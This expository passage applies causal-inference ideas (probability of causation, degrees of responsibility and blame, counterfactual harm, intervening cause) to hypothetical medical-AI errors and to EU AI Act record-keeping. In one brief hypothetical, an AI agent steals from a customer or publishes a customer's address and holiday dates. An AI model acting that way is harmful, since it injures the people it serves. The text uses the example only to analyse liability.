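An average path-specific effect supports only a claim about averages. A claim about one patient also depends on what happened to that patient, and a claim about blame depends on what people could have known and done beforehand.

### The probability that a path caused one outcome

The probability of causation is the chance that an outcome which followed some exposure would not have occurred without it. Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2024), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, divide this probability between paths. One example is the lawsuit accusing Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. The plaintiffs alleged that admissions officers gave these applicants lower personality ratings and rejected some of them as a result. A rejected applicant would want to know how likely it is that this path led to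 their own rejection.

For the laboratory error, assume the following figures.

| Laboratory result | Probability that the AI orders a double dose | Probability of bleeding, normal dose | Probability of bleeding, double dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Overstated | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The error also has a small direct effect, because nurses who see the wrong result watch the patient less closely. When the result is wrong, the AI's response raises the average probability of bleeding by (0.01 − 0.001) × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.00162, or fewer than two extra cases of bleeding per thousand patients.

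Now consider a patient for whom the result was wrong, the AI ordered a double dose and bleeding followed. Let $X$ be the laboratory result, with $x$ for overstated and $x^*$ for correct. Let $D$ be 1 if the AI orders a double dose, and $Y$ be 1 if the patient bleeds. The probability of indirect causation is

$$P\big(Y_{x,D_{x^*}}=0,\;Y_{x^*}=0\mid X=x,\;D=1,\;Y=1\big).$$

This is the chance that the patient would not have bled if the AI had acted as it would have on a correct result, and would not have bled without the error either. Under the assumptions that Rubinstein and colleagues make, it equals

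$$\Big(1-\frac{0.02}{0.20}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{0.001}{0.01}\Big)=0.9\times0.9=0.81.$$

The first factor is the chance that this patient would not have bled on a normal dose. The second is the chance that the AI would not have ordered the double dose without the error.

Out of 100,000 patients with a wrong result, 1,000 get a double dose and 200 of those bleed. Of the 200, 162 would not have bled if the AI had not responded to the error as it did. Dividing 162 by 100,000 gives the average effect of 0.00162, and dividing it by 200 gives the probability of 0.81. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that the AI's response adds almost nothing to the average risk, while a patient who bled could show that it probably caused the bleeding.

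#### When either path would have been enough

Kawakami and Tian (2025), in *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation*, call a case of causation indirect if the AI's changed response would have been enough to cause the bleeding even without the error's direct effect. Rubinstein and colleagues instead call it indirect if the direct effect alone would not have been enough.

| Patients who bled after a wrong result and a double dose | Number | Rubinstein and colleagues | Kawakami and Tian |
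|---|---|---|---|
| Only the path through the AI was enough | 162 | Indirect | Indirect |
| Either path would have been enough | 9 | Direct | Indirect |
| Would have bled without the error | 29 | Neither | Neither |

The definitions also differ if the bleeding required both paths together. Rubinstein and colleagues would call this indirect, while Kawakami and Tian would call it direct. An expert witness who testifies that a path "probably caused" an injury should therefore say which definition they used.

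Kawakami and Tian's two parts always add up to the total and are never negative, so their shares can't reach the absurd sizes found for the thermostat. But a share of zero doesn't mean a path has no effect. Kawakami and Tian analysed a trial of job-search workshops for 899 unemployed people and estimated that the workshop determined whether a participant's depression score crossed a chosen threshold in 23.8% of cases. The indirect part, through confidence in looking for work, accounted for all of this. As they point out, the workshop may still have a direct effect. This is possible because cases in which either path would have been enough count as indirect.

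#### What the figure assumes

The 0.81 depends on the same conditions as an average natural effect, including independence across worlds, and it also requires monotonicity. Here, monotonicity means that the error never stops the AI from ordering a double dose and never prevents bleeding, and that a double dose never prevents bleeding in a patient with a wrong result. No trial can confirm this for individual patients. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) derives a range rather than a single figure, but only for cases with no direct effect and no confounding.

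Even if the assumptions hold, the probability describes a group of patients with the same recorded characteristics. With a software agent, we can sometimes learn more about the individual case. An engineer could rerun the AI on the correct laboratory result with the original random draws. If it still ordered a double dose, the probability of indirect causation would fall to zero. If it ordered a normal dose, the probability would rise to 0.9, and the only remaining doubt would be about the patient's reaction to the drug.

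### Degrees of responsibility and blame

A probability of causation is the probability that the outcome would have been different without the action, which gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a night doctor would have ordered the double dose if the AI had not. The bleeding then doesn't depend on the AI's order, but the order still caused it. Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation handles such cases because, roughly, it counts an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it once we hold certain other facts fixed. If we hold fixed that the doctor ordered nothing, the bleeding depends on the AI's order.

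Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), turn this into a matter of degree. If we would have to change at least $k$ other facts before the outcome depended on an event, the event's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

In an election won 6–5, the result depends on each winning vote, so each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. These degrees don't add up to 1, and in the 6–5 election they add up to 6.

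An agent can have full responsibility in this sense without mediating any of a circumstance's effect. For example, an AI system might give every patient the same harmful drug, whatever their blood pressure. If a patient would have lived without the drug, the system's choice still has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

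Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also consider what else the person could have done and what it would have cost. Let $\delta$ be how much more likely the bad outcome was after action $a$ than after an alternative $a'$, judged before the action, or zero if it was no more likely. Let $c$ be the cost of an action and $N$ a number larger than any of the costs. The blameworthiness of $a$ relative to $a'$ is

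$$\delta\times\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),\,0\big)}{N},$$

and the overall degree is the highest value for any alternative.

Suppose a pharmacist approves the AI's order without checking it. Given what the pharmacist knows, the risk of bleeding is 5% without a check and 1% with one, so $\delta$ is 0.04. If a check takes 10 units of effort and $N$ is 100, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. If $N$ is 20, it is 0.02. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of $N$ is subjective. $N$ sets how much the effort or sacrifice required should excuse someone, so that we need not blame a person who could have saved another only by dying.

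The pharmacist's blameworthiness of 0.036 is far below the 0.81 probability that the AI's response caused the bleeding. The two figures are compatible because the 0.81 is conditional on the patient having bled, while blameworthiness depends only on what the pharmacist could have known beforehand.

Both papers allow for what people *should* have known. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings may believe it is safe, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge that doctor by the probabilities given in the warnings. They apply the same reasoning to a drunk driver who thought an accident was unlikely.

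Blame is harder to assign in groups. If every fisherman in a fleet expects the others to overfish, each can correctly believe that holding back would change nothing, so each has little blame for the collapse of the fish stock. But the group could have prevented the collapse, so its joint degree of blame is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide this joint blame among its members. A system of many software agents with different owners could raise the same problem if each owner reasonably believed that another agent would catch an error.

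### The clinician's 73.5%

In the failed sepsis treatment, the clinician could have overridden the AI at step 10. The AI's later recommendations account for 26.5% of the effect that the override would have had.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects a patient, but perhaps not how the AI will respond, especially if the clinician has never worked with its current version. They would therefore subtract the AI's 26.5% and assign the clinician the remaining 73.5% of the blame. They offer this example to illustrate how their method could refine existing accounts of blame.

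Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, however, uncertainty about the AI's response doesn't remove that path, because the clinician should average over the possible responses. Suppose that, at step 10, a reasonable clinician would expect a 50% chance of success after accepting the recommendation. After an override, the chance would be 80% if the AI then made helpful recommendations and 60% if its recommendations stayed the same. If the clinician considers these two responses equally likely, the expected chance after an override is 70%, which is a reason to override, and $\delta$ is 0.2. Ignoring the AI's response would give a $\delta$ of 0.1.

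A larger problem is that the override's 82% chance of success is a hindsight figure, which the researchers calculated using noise values that fit a run in which treatment had already failed. Taking 73.5% of that effect still gives a hindsight figure. As with the pharmacist, the difference the clinician could have foreseen may have been much smaller. If vasopressors and ventilation looked equally promising at step 10, $\delta$ would be zero, and so would the clinician's blameworthiness.

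The reason the clinician could not predict the AI also matters. If the hospital installed a new version overnight without telling anyone, the clinician's ignorance seems reasonable. If the clinician skipped the training, that ignorance excuses little, as with the doctor who didn't read the warnings.

Assigning the remaining 26.5% to the AI would be a mistake. This share measures how much the AI's later recommendations would have helped if the clinician had overridden it. The AI never had the chance to make them because the clinician accepted the ventilation, and it is not at fault for helpful advice it would have given in other circumstances.

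The AI's actual recommendation of ventilation may well deserve criticism, but that is a different action with its own effect on the outcome. If a developer trained the system on wrong information about vasopressors, we would compare that decision with what the developer could have done instead. We would do the same for a hospital that introduced a new version without training. As in the 6–5 election, these degrees need not add up to 100%, so we need not assign the remaining 26.5% to anyone. A court that divides damages needs shares that add up, but it would have to justify them on other grounds.

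### Harm through another agent's choice

Whether an action harmed someone is a further question, and the answer can depend on whether we count effects that pass through other people's decisions. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened after a default action $\bar a$:

$$\text{harm}=E\big[\max\big(0,\;U(Y_{\bar a})-U(Y)\big)\mid\text{what happened}\big],$$

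where $U$ is how good the outcome is for the person affected. They describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but only the second harms anyone. Half of those it kills would have lived without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1.

Suppose Alice steals one dollar from Bob, and this stops Eve from stealing two. Bob is better off than if Alice had done nothing, so her total harm is zero. Richens and colleagues still conclude that she harmed him, because they think the effect of her theft on Eve should be left out. They therefore use a path-specific measure of harm, which holds Eve's behaviour fixed and gives a harm of one dollar.

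They compare this with a case that has the same causal graph. Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots Bob to spare him the pain. Here they count the effect through Eve, because it was Alice's reason for shooting, and conclude that Alice did not harm Bob overall. So the graph alone doesn't determine whether to count an effect that runs through another person.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to choose the paths that produce the desired answer. They propose that an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being and an alternative action could have led to a better outcome. Because they use actual causation, they can hold Eve's inaction fixed without choosing paths.

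Their definition also avoids a problem with default *actions*. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, comparing the treatment with the one the guidelines recommend shows no harm, because the two are the same. Richens and colleagues would compare it with no treatment instead.

But Beckers and colleagues' definition also requires a choice. By their own account, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in much of Europe. The verdict also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its rules allow the driver 10 seconds to take over. It steers into a fence and injures the driver. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the manufacturer can argue that the injury was justified. If the car could have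 alerted the driver, and the driver could have avoided both collisions, that defence fails. The definition helps identify what the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

A fixed rule that excludes effects passing through other people's choices would work badly for AI agents. It would stop an agent that steals from a customer from claiming credit for deterring another thief, but it would also excuse an agent that publishes a customer's address and holiday dates, since the harm occurs only if a burglar chooses to use them.

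Common-law courts treat cases like the burglar's under the doctrine of intervening cause. A later act by someone else can break the chain of causation between a person's conduct and the harm, especially if the act was deliberate and hard to foresee. The later act usually does not break the chain if the risk of such an act is what made the conduct careless. Burglary is an obvious risk of publishing an address and holiday dates, so the burglar's free choice would probably not relieve the agent's operator of liability.

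Unlike a path-specific effect, the doctrine gives a yes-or-no answer. It usually requires people to foresee only the general kind of event, not its details. A clinician who overrides an AI can expect it to revise its later advice, even without knowing which drug it will recommend. By that test, the AI's response would be a weak excuse for the clinician in the sepsis case. It is less clear how courts would treat an AI's response as an intervening act in general, because the doctrine gives special weight to voluntary human choices.

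### Evidence under the EU AI Act

A person harmed by an AI-assisted decision will need records to support any of these claims. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role. According to Mahale, this right has applied since 2 August 2026.

The duties that would produce much of the evidence apply later. Mahale reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the record-keeping duty in Article 12 and the technical documentation duty in Article 11 from that date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. According to the regulation's recitals, the reason was delays to technical standards and to the appointment of national authorities. For 16 months, someone can ask for an explanation of a decision even though the Act doesn't yet require the provider to have built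 in the logging that could support that explanation.

The Act does not require anyone to calculate a path-specific effect, and an explanation can describe an AI system's role accurately without saying what would have happened otherwise. In the laboratory case, a claim about how much of the error's harm ran through the AI would need records of:

- **The full input at every step.** An engineer has to replace the wrong laboratory result with the correct one and leave everything else unchanged.
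- **The exact system.** This includes the model version, instructions, tools and sampling settings, all in a form that someone can still run.
- **The random draws, labelled by step.** Without them, a rerun shows what the system tends to do and not what it would have done for this patient.
- **Everything that tools returned, with times.** A database may have changed since the original decision.
- **What other people saw and did.** The nurses' reactions are part of the direct path, and the AI system's own logs may not include them.

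Mahale argues for recording the random draws so a reader can tell whether a zero effect means that a step had no influence or that its effects cancelled out. Mahale also notes that none of the records the Act requires would show whether a provider has named the step with the largest effect or the point of commitment.

Such detailed logs would contain a lot of medical information, so a hospital would have to weigh their value as evidence against patients' privacy. Even complete logs would not show how this patient would have reacted to a normal dose. The reviewer would still need data from other patients and the assumptions behind the 0.81 to estimate that.
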